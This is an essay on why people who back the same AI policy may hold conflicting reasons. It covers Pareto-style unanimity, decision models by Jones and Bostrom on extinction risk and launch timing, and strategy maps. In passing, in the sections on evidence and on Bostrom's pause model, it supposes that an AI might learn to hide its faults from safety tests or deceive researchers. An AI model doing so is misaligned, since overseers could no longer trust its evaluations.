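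The third premise is the easiest to reject, since a real organisation could send economists to find out whether T's businesses would come. Mongin includes it because defenders of the Pareto principle assume an observer who adds nothing to what the public thinks. He accepts that an observer might favour the bridge, but only by deciding that one of the two groups was right. He also does not think the conflict is a reason against building the bridge.

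Mongin's definition covers any difference in reasons, but the fourth premise of his argument applies only when the reasons conflict. Spycatcher's and Jailer's reasons both favour security, so an observer who accepts either has some reason to support security.

Mongin also thought that people can conflict in this way without disagreeing about any fact. In a second version of the story, everyone knows that the bridge will both destroy the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The "cynics" want the traditional way of life destroyed but don't want the poor to be more comfortable, because comfortable people make more political demands. The "sentimentalists" want the poor to be more comfortable and regret losing the traditional way of life. Both groups support the bridge because each thinks the effect it wants outweighs the other. In AI policy, two people might agree that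 a licensing law would slow AI down and entrench the largest companies. A safety campaigner could support the law because it slows AI down, despite the entrenchment, while a shareholder in one of those companies could accept the slowdown for the sake of the entrenchment.

### Whether any shared forecast would do

Many economists would accept the cynics' and sentimentalists' agreement, because they think beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong. On this view, agreement is suspect only when it depends on conflicting beliefs, as in the duel between two gentlemen who are each at least 85 percent sure of winning. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, but not that the duel shouldn't take place. They would have society respect unanimity only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. They prove that a society following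 this rule must combine its members' probabilities, and separately their values, by something like a weighted average. If winning is worth 1 to each man, losing −5 and calling off the duel 0, then with equal weights the duel scores −2 whoever wins, and calling it off scores 0.

That rule doesn't support many sensible deals between people who see the odds differently, so Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) proposed a weaker condition in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. Everyone involved must prefer the option given their own beliefs, and there must be at least one forecast under which they would all still prefer it, even if nobody holds that forecast.

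Bets fail this condition. Suppose Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks there is a one-third chance, and they bet a dollar each on it. No single probability would lead both to expect a profit. An investment in a start-up can meet the condition. Suppose Agnes gives her company a 90 percent chance of making $10 million, but won't risk the $1 million it needs. Barry puts the chance at only 30 percent, and offers the money for half the profit. He expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. Agnes risks nothing, so both would expect to gain even if she shared his estimate.

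Gilboa and colleagues also prove that an observer can check for a shared forecast without knowing what anyone believes. Give each person i a weight λᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. A suitable forecast exists if and only if, for every choice of weights, there is some state of the world s in which

Σ λᵢ × uᵢ(policy, s) > Σ λᵢ × uᵢ(alternative, s)

An agreement is contradictory if there is a set of weights for which the policy never does better than the alternative. Equal weights show this for Hawk and Dove, because one gains a point and the other loses a point whether or not the controls produce a monopoly, so the two cancel out. No such weights exist for Spycatcher and Jailer, because if both threats are real, each gains 8, and any weighted average of their gains is also 8.

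The method requires knowing everyone's values. In finance, a regulator can assume that a pension fund wants money and dislikes risk. AI advocates rarely publish how good or bad they think each outcome would be, so an observer would have to ask them.

The condition also depends on which possibilities the observer lists. Suppose someone adds a state in which chip controls bring everlasting peace. Hawk and Dove both give this no chance, but a forecast that made it likely would lead both to want the controls, so their agreement would now meet the condition. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) offers a stricter alternative, under which everyone must prefer the option on each person's actual beliefs. This is the test for a robust agreement, and a state that nobody believes in can't affect it. The drawback is that an observer has to find out what everyone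 believes. Gilboa and colleagues also defend considering forecasts that nobody holds, because when people disagree, at least one of them is wrong and perhaps all are.

Bundling can also let a provision pass that would fail on its own. Suppose a bill combines Hawk and Dove's chip controls with a research fund worth 2 points to each of them. In every state the bill scores 3 for one and 1 for the other, so it passes, though the controls alone would fail. According to *Regulation based on differences in beliefs*, a regulator who wants to avoid this kind of inconsistency, and to allow trades between people with the same beliefs, can't object to any trade. Someone who wants to know why a coalition supports a bill should therefore test each provision separately.

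People who share a forecast can still have contradictory reasons for their positions on a policy, because forecasts are often vague. In an example from *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025), two politicians, Ann and Bob, both think the chance of an event is between 20 and 80 percent. Under a reform, Ann would gain 30 points if the event happens and lose 70 if it doesn't, and the reverse is true for Bob. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, Ann because the chance might be 80 percent and Bob because it might be 20 percent. Yet the reform would leave them with an average loss of 20 points whether or not the event happens. Two people who say they are equally uncertain about AI could also refuse to rule out a policy for opposite reasons.

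Agreement on a precise probability can also mislead an observer. Mongin describes an urn in which, say, 5 percent of the balls are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Both then say that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Each would say this only after drawing a white ball, since the other person's ball is probably black. The observer can therefore work out that both drew white and that the total is two, which is even. The two people would have seen this themselves if they had compared notes. When AI experts with private evidence agree on a forecast, an observer should likewise find out what each of them has seen.

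### The case for leaving reasons unsettled

Lawyers have long reached agreement without settling the reasons. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, called the results "incompletely theorized agreements". In the kind that interested him most, people agree on a particular result, and perhaps on a modest explanation of it, but not on any deeper principle. For example, people support laws to protect endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, want stable ecosystems, or hope that obscure plants will yield medicines.

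Sunstein also describes how the seven members of the US Sentencing Commission drew up guidelines for federal judges. Some people wanted punishments to match the seriousness of the crime, but the members disagreed about which crimes were more serious. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime, but nobody had evidence of how small changes in a sentence affected behaviour. The commission gave up on theory and based its guidelines mainly on average past sentences.

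Sunstein lists seven advantages of such agreements. They let people who disagree deeply live together and respect one another. They suit officials with little time, and they leave room for moral views to change. They make defeat easier to bear, because the losers "lose a decision, but not the world". He admits that agreement doesn't guarantee a good result, and that the commission may have copied the ignorance or prejudice of earlier judges.

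Little of this conflicts with Mongin, who denies that agreement shows a policy to be good, because the advantages Sunstein describes are mostly about peace, respect and getting things done. Sunstein's case is strongest for courts, since judges have many cases to decide and no mandate from voters to impose a philosophy. In democratic politics, he says, people may freely argue from grand theories, which were important to the New Deal and the women's movement. AI policy is mostly a matter for legislatures and governments, where there is less reason to keep quiet about the deeper disagreement.

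In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) recommended that people working on AI policy use incompletely theorized agreements, in which people back the same policy for different reasons. They saw a field divided between people worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and people worried about much more capable AI in the future. They feared that policymakers would treat the divided field as competing interest groups. They found a hopeful precedent in the scientists who kept a united front against anti-missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting those defences.

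Stix and Maas set two conditions for this kind of agreement. The underlying dispute must look intractable, either because nobody can settle it soon or because there isn't time to argue it through, and the practical problem must be urgent. They suggest four areas where both sides could work together:

- norms for publishing research that people could misuse
- rules for military AI
- protection of public debate from AI-generated disinformation
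- limits on the use of AI to manipulate people

On manipulation, one side might worry about companies that profit from surveillance, and the other about a future government using AI to make its values permanent. Both could be right, so their reasons would at least be compatible. But the four areas are suggestions, and Stix and Maas don't report on any coalition that tested them, apart from mentioning earlier joint work on military AI.

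They also describe three weaknesses of such an agreement. It may be brittle, because people who haven't discussed their reasons can't tell when they will start to disagree. It is a stopgap, and settling on one policy too soon could cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. It may also be too vague to be useful. Everyone can agree that developers should "ensure responsible AI development", but a government needs something more specific to carry out, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

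The condition about intractable disputes is harder to meet now than in 2021. Stix and Maas cited researchers who expected human-level machine intelligence within five decades, so the two sides could expect to keep disagreeing for a long time. Some forecasters, including Kokotajlo, now expect AI to surpass human experts within a few years. If they are right, events will settle much of the dispute while a typical law passed today is still in force, and people who agree on a policy today should discuss what they will do when that happens.

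### Combining advice instead of forecasts

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that when someone takes several views of AI seriously, it is often better to combine the recommendations that follow from each view than to average the beliefs themselves.

He gives the example of a student considering applying to MIT. On one view, the student will probably get in and regret going. On the other, the student has almost no chance of getting in but would love it there. With invented numbers, the first view might give a 90 percent chance of admission and a 10 percent chance of being happy if admitted, and the second might reverse those figures. Either way, the chance of getting in and being happy is 9 percent. But if the student averages the two estimates of admission and the two estimates of happiness, each comes to 50 percent, which gives a 25 percent chance of success. On both views the application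 isn't worth much effort, but averaging makes it look much more attractive.

A careful person could avoid this by averaging only the final 9 percent figures. Ngo knows this, but thinks people often average question by question in practice. He also points out that worldviews with different values have no common unit for averaging their final scores. He would instead judge each worldview by how useful its advice has been, and give it more influence over the decisions that matter most according to that worldview. For example, each worldview could determine how part of a shared budget is spent.

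A critic objected that this makes the problem worse because it treats each worldview as a whole, without examining the beliefs inside it. The critic argued that most worldviews include firm claims about only a few subjects, so they seldom conflict. When they do, as over whether alignment is solvable, the critic would accept that one of them must be wrong and examine both to find the error. Ngo replied that broad worldviews conflict more often than that, and that two sets of advice may be almost entirely consistent even when the beliefs behind them aren't. He agreed that examining the beliefs is better when people have time, and the two ended up with fairly close views.

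The critic's point matters when judging a coalition. Someone who compared only recommendations would count Hawk and Dove as two votes for chip controls and miss that the votes depend on opposite forecasts. Ngo's method is more useful for a group that must decide this month and knows it can't settle its differences.

### When agreements end

An agreement can end when new evidence arrives, when people have to decide the details, or when they have completed the first step. The table shows what to expect in each case.

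| Agreement | Test | New evidence | Choice of details | After the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | All would want the policy on each supporter's forecast | It lasts even if one supporter's forecast proves right | Some may want much more of the policy than others | It lasts only if the next step is also good on every forecast |
| Compatible | All would want it on some shared forecast | People leave if their own reason proves false | Each wants a version aimed at their own concern | Each turns to a different problem |
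| Contradictory | No shared forecast would make all want it | Someone leaves if the dispute is settled | Each wants changes that the other would hate | The results may show who was wrong |

Spycatcher and Jailer, for example, might build a secure data centre together and then disagree about whether to spend the remaining money on vetting staff or on restricting what the AI can do.

Evidence can divide people even if their predictions have always matched. Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of Disagreement*, point out that early astronomers made very similar predictions about where the planets would appear, whether they put the Earth or the Sun at the centre of the universe. Both sides could also explain why the stars looked the same size all year. Those who put the Earth at the centre thought the stars stayed the same distance from it, while those who put the Sun there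 thought the stars were too far away for the Earth's movement to matter. Only a few observations, such as the cycles of Venus, could separate the two theories. A good result on an AI safety test could likewise reassure one supporter of a policy and persuade another that the AI had learned to hide its faults.

The AI Futures Project's staff have agreed on one chip policy and disagreed on another. In the guest post for the group, Marsh compared policies across the four routes to AGI, from an agreed slowdown to an unrestrained race. On the second route, the US government builds a lead of at least a year and uses that time for safety research. Marsh proposes a chip registry, a database of where advanced chips are and who owns them. Marsh thinks it would do little harm on any of these routes and would make a deal with China easier.

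The staff disagree about export controls, which look good on some routes and bad on others. Marsh thinks controls would probably help on the second route if AGI comes soon, because China would have fewer chips. But they also encourage smuggling, and hidden chips make an agreement harder to verify. Marsh is more enthusiastic about a version that would let China buy chips with built-in verification, which could serve both purposes.

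Details also mattered for data-centre security. Marsh worried that security strong enough to stop a foreign state would hide AI progress from outsiders. The group later proposed in *AI 2040* to protect the model weights and publish nearly everything else, which largely answers that worry.

The staff of one small organisation have much more in common than the members of most coalitions, so their agreement on a registry is weak evidence that a wider group would stay united. For example, an official who wanted to catch smugglers could support the first step, in which US intelligence agencies locate the world's chips. But Marsh would later like to make the registry international or check it against a Chinese one, and the same official might well refuse to show Beijing the list.

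## How the same forecasts lead to opposed plans

Two advisers who share a forecast about AI but want opposite policies often disagree about some other question of fact that neither has mentioned. A mathematical model can rule this out by giving everyone the same beliefs, so any remaining disagreement must come from their values or from the rule they use to decide. Charles Jones used models of this kind in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) to study how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for economic growth.

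### When to stop a profitable but dangerous AI

Jones, an economist at Stanford, supposes that advanced AI would make consumption per person grow by g = 10 percent a year, about five times the usual American rate. Using the AI also carries a probability δ (delta) of human extinction each year. Society chooses only T, the number of years to use it. Humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), and everyone then enjoys the higher consumption forever. Extinction scores zero, so the best T is the one that maximises

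e^(−δT) × u(c)

where c is consumption after T years, and u(c) is the utility of living for a year at that level.

Suppose society uses the AI for a little longer. The cost is a chance δ of losing u(c). The benefit is that consumption rises by a fraction g, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one extra unit of consumption. Society should stop when the cost catches up with the benefit, which happens when δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c). Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) gives the stopping rule:

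v(c) = g / δ, where v(c) = u(c) / [c × u′(c)]

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Economists estimate the value of life from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. For a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, they estimate about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption, and Jones sets v at 6 today.

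As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less and an extra year of life matters more, so v rises while the AI is running. If δ is 1 percent, g/δ is 10, and society should keep running the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ (gamma). When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. When γ is 2 or 3, extra consumption loses its value much faster, and utility cannot rise above a fixed ceiling.

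| γ | v(c), if consumption today is 1 | Consumption when v reaches 10 | Years of AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 6 + log c | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

With log utility, for example, log c has to rise by 4, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10 percent a year. The chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent. Three advisers with these values would agree about everything AI will do. But after three years, the adviser with γ = 3 would already have called for a shutdown, while the adviser with log utility would want to keep AI running for another 37 years.

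If δ is 2 percent, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so none of the three would ever start. They will always agree about whether to start, because γ affects how fast v rises but not where it begins. All of them would start if δ is below about 1.7 percent (10 percent divided by 6), and only then. An adviser's wish to start is therefore evidence about δ but not about γ. To learn about γ, a reader would have to ask when the adviser would stop.

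Jones describes his two values for δ as "completely made up". Doubling δ changes the best policy under log utility from forty years of AI to none, so a government can't use the model to choose a policy. Jones says his results are neither predictive nor prescriptive, according to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR). He also suggests there that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person, and that people in poor countries may have good reason to accept more risk.

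His formula shows why. Someone with γ = 2 who lives on half the average American's consumption values a year of life at 7 × 0.5 − 1 = 2.5 years of their own consumption. Even if δ is 2 percent, this person would want to use AI for about 5.4 years and accept a 10 percent risk of extinction. The average American with the same forecast and utility function would never start, because they consume more.

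### AI that lengthens lives

Cautious people accept little risk in this model because more wealth can improve their lives only slightly. As Jones (2025) put it in a set of slides, "We do not need a 4th flat screen TV". If γ is 2, life today has a utility of 6 and the maximum is 7, so even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better.

Longer life is different. In a second model, Jones assumes that without AI, the economy would grow by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people would die each year. Adopting AI in this model carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for three kinds of benefit.

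| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half as many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

A cautious person would accept a far higher risk of extinction to halve the death rate than to become infinitely rich. Most of this effect comes from how Jones values future years. Jones discounts them by 1 percent a year, and a 1 percent annual chance of death lowers their expected value by another 1 percent a year, so the future is worth 1/0.02 = 50 years of life today. If AI halves the death rate, the future is worth 1/0.015, or about 67 years. Risking the 50 years to get 67 is worthwhile if the risk of extinction is below 25 percent, even if nobody gets richer. Jones says that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both affect the chance of dying.

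The evidence that would change someone's recommendation therefore depends on their values. Suppose two advisers both think that adopting AI carries a 10 percent risk of extinction. The first has near-log utility and would adopt AI whether or not it cures diseases. The second has γ = 3 and would adopt it only if it does, so evidence about AI's medical potential could change only the second adviser's recommendation.

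### Counting only people now alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is best known for warning about the dangers of AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers much larger medical benefits than Jones does. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. That condition is ageing and disease, which together with other causes kill 170,000 people a day. He takes a person-affecting view, in which only people who already exist count.

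His simplest model has two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, they have 1,400, unless the launch goes wrong, which happens with probability x and kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. This is the two-outcome threshold again, with 1,360 years to gain and 40 to lose.

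Bostrom gets the 40 years by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from life expectancy at birth, about 73. This slightly understates the time left, because people who have already reached 30 can expect to live past 73. He gets the 1,400 years by assuming that medicine would keep everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year (1/0.0007 is roughly 1,400). Modest errors in these figures barely change the result. With 50 years left instead of 40, and 1,250 to gain instead of 1,400, the break-even risk is still 96 percent. The result depends much more on whether superintelligence would stop ageing. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33 percent.

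Safety research might reduce the risk, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait. Let m₀ be a person's yearly chance of death before the launch (1/40), m₁ the chance after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Rearranging his solution shows that life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place once the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

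If research doesn't reduce the risk, r is zero and p* is 97 percent, as before. If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, r is about 0.105 and p* is about 19 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent today would therefore wait only eight months.

Bostrom then changes how people value the extra years. The table gives the best waiting time under three forecasts.

| How people value extra years | 50% risk that never falls | 50% risk, falling by 1% a year | 20% risk, falling by 10% a year |
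|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts the same | Launch at once | Launch at once | 8 months |
| People discount later years by 3% a year | Never launch | 29 years | 2.6 years |
| As above, but life after the launch is twice as good | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| As above, but each extra year adds a little less than the one before | Launch at once | 4.4 years | 1.1 years |

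Everyone in a given column agrees about the risk and how fast it will fall. If the risk is 50 percent and never falls, someone who counts every year equally would launch immediately, while someone who discounts later years would never launch, because centuries of extra life are worth much less to them. If the person who discounts later years also expected life to become twice as good, they would launch immediately too. That expectation is partly a forecast of what superintelligence could do for people and partly a judgement about what makes life good.

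The best policy also depends on a person's age. Someone with ten years left has about a 1 in 10 chance of dying each year. Under the last forecast in the table, p* for this person is 48 percent, so they would launch at once. Bostrom infers that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than those who are comfortable and secure. A government that gave extra weight to the worst-off would therefore tend to launch earlier.

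### Move fast, then pause

In a more detailed model, Bostrom separates the time it takes to build AGI from a deliberate pause before companies deploy it widely. He assumes safety research goes fastest just after AGI is built, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for nearly four months, then 25 percent a year for a year, and more slowly after that.

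Suppose AGI is five years away, launching it today would carry a 20 percent risk, and research reduces this risk by 5 percent a year until AGI arrives. The best pause is then about nine months. If society could also choose when AGI arrives, the best plan would be the one Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which is to build AGI immediately and then pause for about 16 months, the combined length of the two periods of fast research.

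The advice to hurry depends on the assumption that research on the finished system is unusually productive. Someone could share all of Bostrom's values and still reject this assumption, for example because they think researchers can't safely study a system that might deceive them. He also worries that a pause might come too early, move AI development into military projects or become permanent. He thinks a pause by a single leading company would avoid many of these problems, because it would end by itself when a competitor caught up.

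Bostrom points out that policies with other purposes, such as chip export restrictions, probably also slow AI down. Two people could agree on how much the restrictions slow it down and still disagree about whether that is a benefit or a drawback, because one wants superintelligence soon and the other wants more time.

### The objections to Bostrom's paper

Bostrom told one critic that his simple model shows only that launching superintelligence would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97 percent. He said the model leaves out many important things, including how the benefits and harms are distributed, and he does not think it makes a 97 percent risk acceptable. In reply to comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but that it might deserve a place in a "moral parliament" of several views. In the paper,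 he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Bostrom's paper still shocked people who knew his earlier work, including the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström asked whether Bostrom had stopped believing that AI might well cause human extinction, or had joined those who would be happy for AI to replace humanity. He found that Bostrom had done neither. Bostrom had reached a new conclusion by counting only people alive today. Someone who had read only the slogan about harbours could easily have guessed that he had become more optimistic about the danger.

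Häggström has four main objections:

- Bostrom leaves out future generations, although many people alive today care about them.
- He measures how long and how well people live and mostly ignores what they want. Häggström thinks that if you asked ordinary people what risk of extinction they would accept in order to live to 1,000, they would find even 1 percent absurd.
- He says nothing about consent. Häggström thinks that nobody should build superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees.
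- His disclaimers let him avoid responsibility for advice that policymakers may take literally.

The last objection is partly unfair, since Bostrom states the restriction to "existing people" in his subtitle and explains it in the introduction. But policymakers may well remember the comparison with surgery and forget the restriction. The objection about consent concerns who should decide, so it would stand even if Bostrom's calculations were right. When a commenter made a similar point, Bostrom replied that a patient has the final say over surgery but may still want someone to analyse the options.

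Another commenter argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. A defender of the person-affecting view replied that most people behave as if they care mainly about those already alive, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people, when asked in the simplest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. This is weak evidence for the view itself, because people can care much less about future generations than about their own families without being indifferent to extinction.

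Even a little concern for future people makes a large difference. One critic imagined that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for all future generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, they could then wait about 11 years before launch instead of eight months, reducing the risk at launch from 19 percent to about 6.

The same critic noticed that Bostrom's simple model treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people, as long as the survivors live for 1,400 years. Most people would be horrified by a plan to kill 97 percent of humanity for the benefit of the rest. Anyone who cares at all about the future should think the gamble is even worse, because it would probably leave nobody alive. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may be worse than allowing technology to progress,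 even if the numbers are the same, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes. These replies explain why the plan to kill people is wrong, but they don't make the gamble more attractive.

### Counting future generations

Bostrom contrasts the person-affecting view with an impersonal one, which also counts everyone who might live in the future. He took the impersonal view in most of his earlier work. In 2003 he argued that even very long delays to technology could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In a 2013 paper that Häggström quotes, he estimated that reducing extinction risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives.

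If 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence would have saved them all, a year's delay means about 62 million preventable deaths. On the 2013 estimate, the delay is still worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point. The same author's models thus support waiting for a tiny gain in safety if future people count, but launching within months at a 19 percent risk if only people alive today do. He left the impersonal analysis, which counts future people, out of the 2026 paper because the paper was already long.

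Giving more weight to the future can justify taking more risk. Jones tried a much lower discount rate in a scenario where AI makes everyone infinitely rich. With γ = 2, the lower rate cut the highest acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent if AI had no effect on mortality, but raised it from 30 to 91 percent if AI halved the death rate, because future generations would live longer too. But Jones's model only compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. If society could wait until AI was safer and then get the same medical benefits, future generations would lose little from the delay.

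Jones notes that waiting may be best if it reduces the risk. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended Jones's model to include safety progress during a pause. He later found that an error in the code had hidden some cases in which pausing was the best choice.

### Three ways to disagree about the same odds

People who share a forecast can disagree about whose welfare counts, how steeply value rises with wealth or years of life, and how to turn odds and values into a decision. People often mix these differences together in real arguments, but small examples can separate them.

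**How long to wait for safer AI depends on whose welfare counts.** An individual who waits may die of something else first, whereas humanity loses its future only if some other disaster causes extinction in the meantime. Suppose the chance of such a disaster is 0.1 percent a year (an invented figure) and a successful superintelligence would remove it. In the formula for p*, m₀ is then 0.001 and m₁ is zero. If the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, humanity does best to wait 29 years, until the risk is below 1 percent. The average person now alive would do best to wait eight months. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) likewise found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity.

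Both sides can still agree on some policies. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculated that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. In most of the cases he considered, a country could justify spending at least 1 percent of its income a year on reducing the risk from AI, even if it gave no weight to future generations. Someone who wants to launch within months and someone who wants to wait for decades could therefore both support a large budget for safety research.

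The break-even risk depends on how steeply the value of life rises with its length. For a 30-year-old who expects to die at 70 without superintelligence and would live for another 1,400 years with it, the break-even risk is 97 percent if every year counts the same. If the value of life rises with the square root of its length, it is 1 − √40/√1,400, or 83 percent. Some people think that a life is complete at about 70 and that later years add nothing. For them, any risk would be too high unless superintelligence also made the years before 70 better. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and suspects that people hold it because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. If he is right, some of what looks like a difference in values is a difference in beliefs about what old age would be like.

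Advisers who agree on a forecast can still recommend opposed plans if they use different decision rules. Suppose two advisers, Averager and Guardian, agree that going ahead with AI has a 95 percent chance of an outcome worth 100 and a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe worth 0, while a halt is certain to yield 60. Averager uses expected value, which is 95 for going ahead, so Averager wants to go ahead. Guardian gives half the weight to expected value and half to the worst possible outcome. Going ahead then scores 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 0 = 47.5, which is less than the 60 for a halt, so Guardian wants to halt.

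Jones's models treat a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying either way. He acknowledges that many people consider the chance of extinction worse. A rule like Guardian's could explain why, since the worst result of that gamble is that nobody survives, while nine-tenths of humanity would survive the certain loss.

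A reader could not tell from Guardian's recommendation alone that Guardian uses an unusual rule. A third adviser, Dreader, uses expected value like Averager but scores a catastrophe at −800. For Dreader, going ahead is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 800 = 55, so Dreader also wants to halt. If new research cut the chance of catastrophe to 1 percent, Dreader's score for going ahead would rise to 91, and Dreader would then favor going ahead. Guardian's score would rise only to 49.5, and it would stay below 60 even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a million. To change Guardian's mind, researchers would have to rule out a catastrophe or find a way to make the worst outcome less bad.

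## Working back from a plan to its author's cruxes

Readers often work back from a plan to its author's beliefs by an argument that they never spell out. In full, it goes like this:

1. The author recommends policy X.
2. X is the best policy only if belief B is true.
3. The reader knows the author's values.
4. The author reasons consistently and says what they think.
5. B is therefore the author's crux.

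The conclusion follows from the premises. A consistent author who stopped believing B would see that X was no longer the best policy and would drop it, so B would be a crux. But in AI policy the premises are often false, or nobody knows whether they are true.

Séb Krier criticised Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the discussion of *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* (2026), one of the plan's authors made this kind of inference about him, writing that the central disagreement was over whether AGI and superintelligence are "real or not", and that almost everything else followed from it. A commenter offered themselves as a counterexample, saying they believed in both and were still sceptical of Plan A, partly because of that belief.

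The plan's author had more to go on than Krier's opposition. Krier had written that he did not expect the economy to grow by 50 percent in 2032, and that the scenario moved far too quickly from AI systems that can do tasks to robots that replace almost all labour. But someone could say both things because they doubt that AI will become so capable, or because they think it will but expect the economy to take longer to change. The plan's author thought that the usual reason in such disputes is doubt about AI's capabilities, while another commenter thought it is usually the expectation of slower economic change.

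Krier and the group also disagreed about what Plan A recommends. Krier read it as endorsing de facto nationalisation of AI companies. The group denied this and pointed to its market-based proposals, such as cap-and-trade schemes, though one commenter thought Krier's description was fair. Plan A is a scenario, and the group concedes that it could have separated its forecasts from its advice more clearly. The group also says that events will never unfold exactly as the plan describes. Readers may therefore need to check what a plan recommends before they infer its author's beliefs from it.

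### Reading a strategy table backwards

To know that X is best only if B is true, a reader needs some account of which beliefs lead to which policies. Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024), in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, drew one up as a heat map. After reviewing the literature and talking to experts, they sorted most AI governance proposals into three strategies:

- Under cooperative development, governments regulate AI and work with trustworthy developers, who build defences against dangerous AI before it spreads. Martin and colleagues list Anthropic among the supporters.
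- Under strategic advantage, the United States or a group of allies takes over its AI companies, more or less formally, and races to build aligned AI first. Aschenbrenner is an example.
- Under a global moratorium, governments jointly control chips and large training runs to slow or stop the most advanced AI. MIRI is an example.

One axis of the heat map is the time until transformative AI, from about three years to more than thirty. Martin and colleagues define transformative AI as AI that can fully replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. The other axis is alignment difficulty, on a scale from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, current training methods are good enough. At levels 4 to 7, developers need methods that are still experimental. At levels 8 to 10, they need a fundamentally new approach, or the problem has no solution.

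Martin and colleagues used their judgement to fill in the cells. They assumed that all three strategies are possible, that China might negotiate in good faith, and that governments can write safety rules that work. The table below reverses their map by listing, for each strategy, the main forecasts that favour it.

| Strategy | Forecasts that favour it |
|---|---|
| Cooperative development | Easy alignment with more than about five years to go, or any difficulty with well over twenty years to go |
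| Strategic advantage | Easy alignment with less than five years to go, or moderate difficulty with somewhat longer |
| Global moratorium | Very hard alignment with less than about ten years to go, or almost any difficulty if AI is extremely close |

Someone who starts with a forecast gets fairly clear advice from this, but someone who starts with a strategy learns much less about the forecast behind it, because each strategy fills many cells. For example, two people might both support a moratorium. The first thinks that nobody will ever align a superhuman AI and expects transformative AI in eight years. The second thinks alignment is easy but expects transformative AI in two years, before society can defend itself against people who misuse it. Alignment difficulty is a crux only for the first, who would change their mind if shown a proof that alignment is easy. Timelines are a crux for both,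 because strong evidence that transformative AI was 25 years away would persuade them to switch to cooperative development.

The map is more useful to a reader who already knows one of the two forecasts. If two people both expect transformative AI in eight years, the map implies that the one proposing a moratorium thinks alignment is very hard, while the one proposing cooperative development probably thinks it is fairly easy.

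"Short timelines" alone would be a poor guide to someone's strategy. For a person who thinks alignment is easy, the map favours cooperation if transformative AI is ten years away, a race if it is four years away, and a halt if it is two. The advice can also change as time passes, even if the person's forecast doesn't. Suppose in December 2024 this person expected transformative AI at the start of 2031. They then had six years, so the map favoured cooperation. By December 2026 they had four, so it favoured a race.

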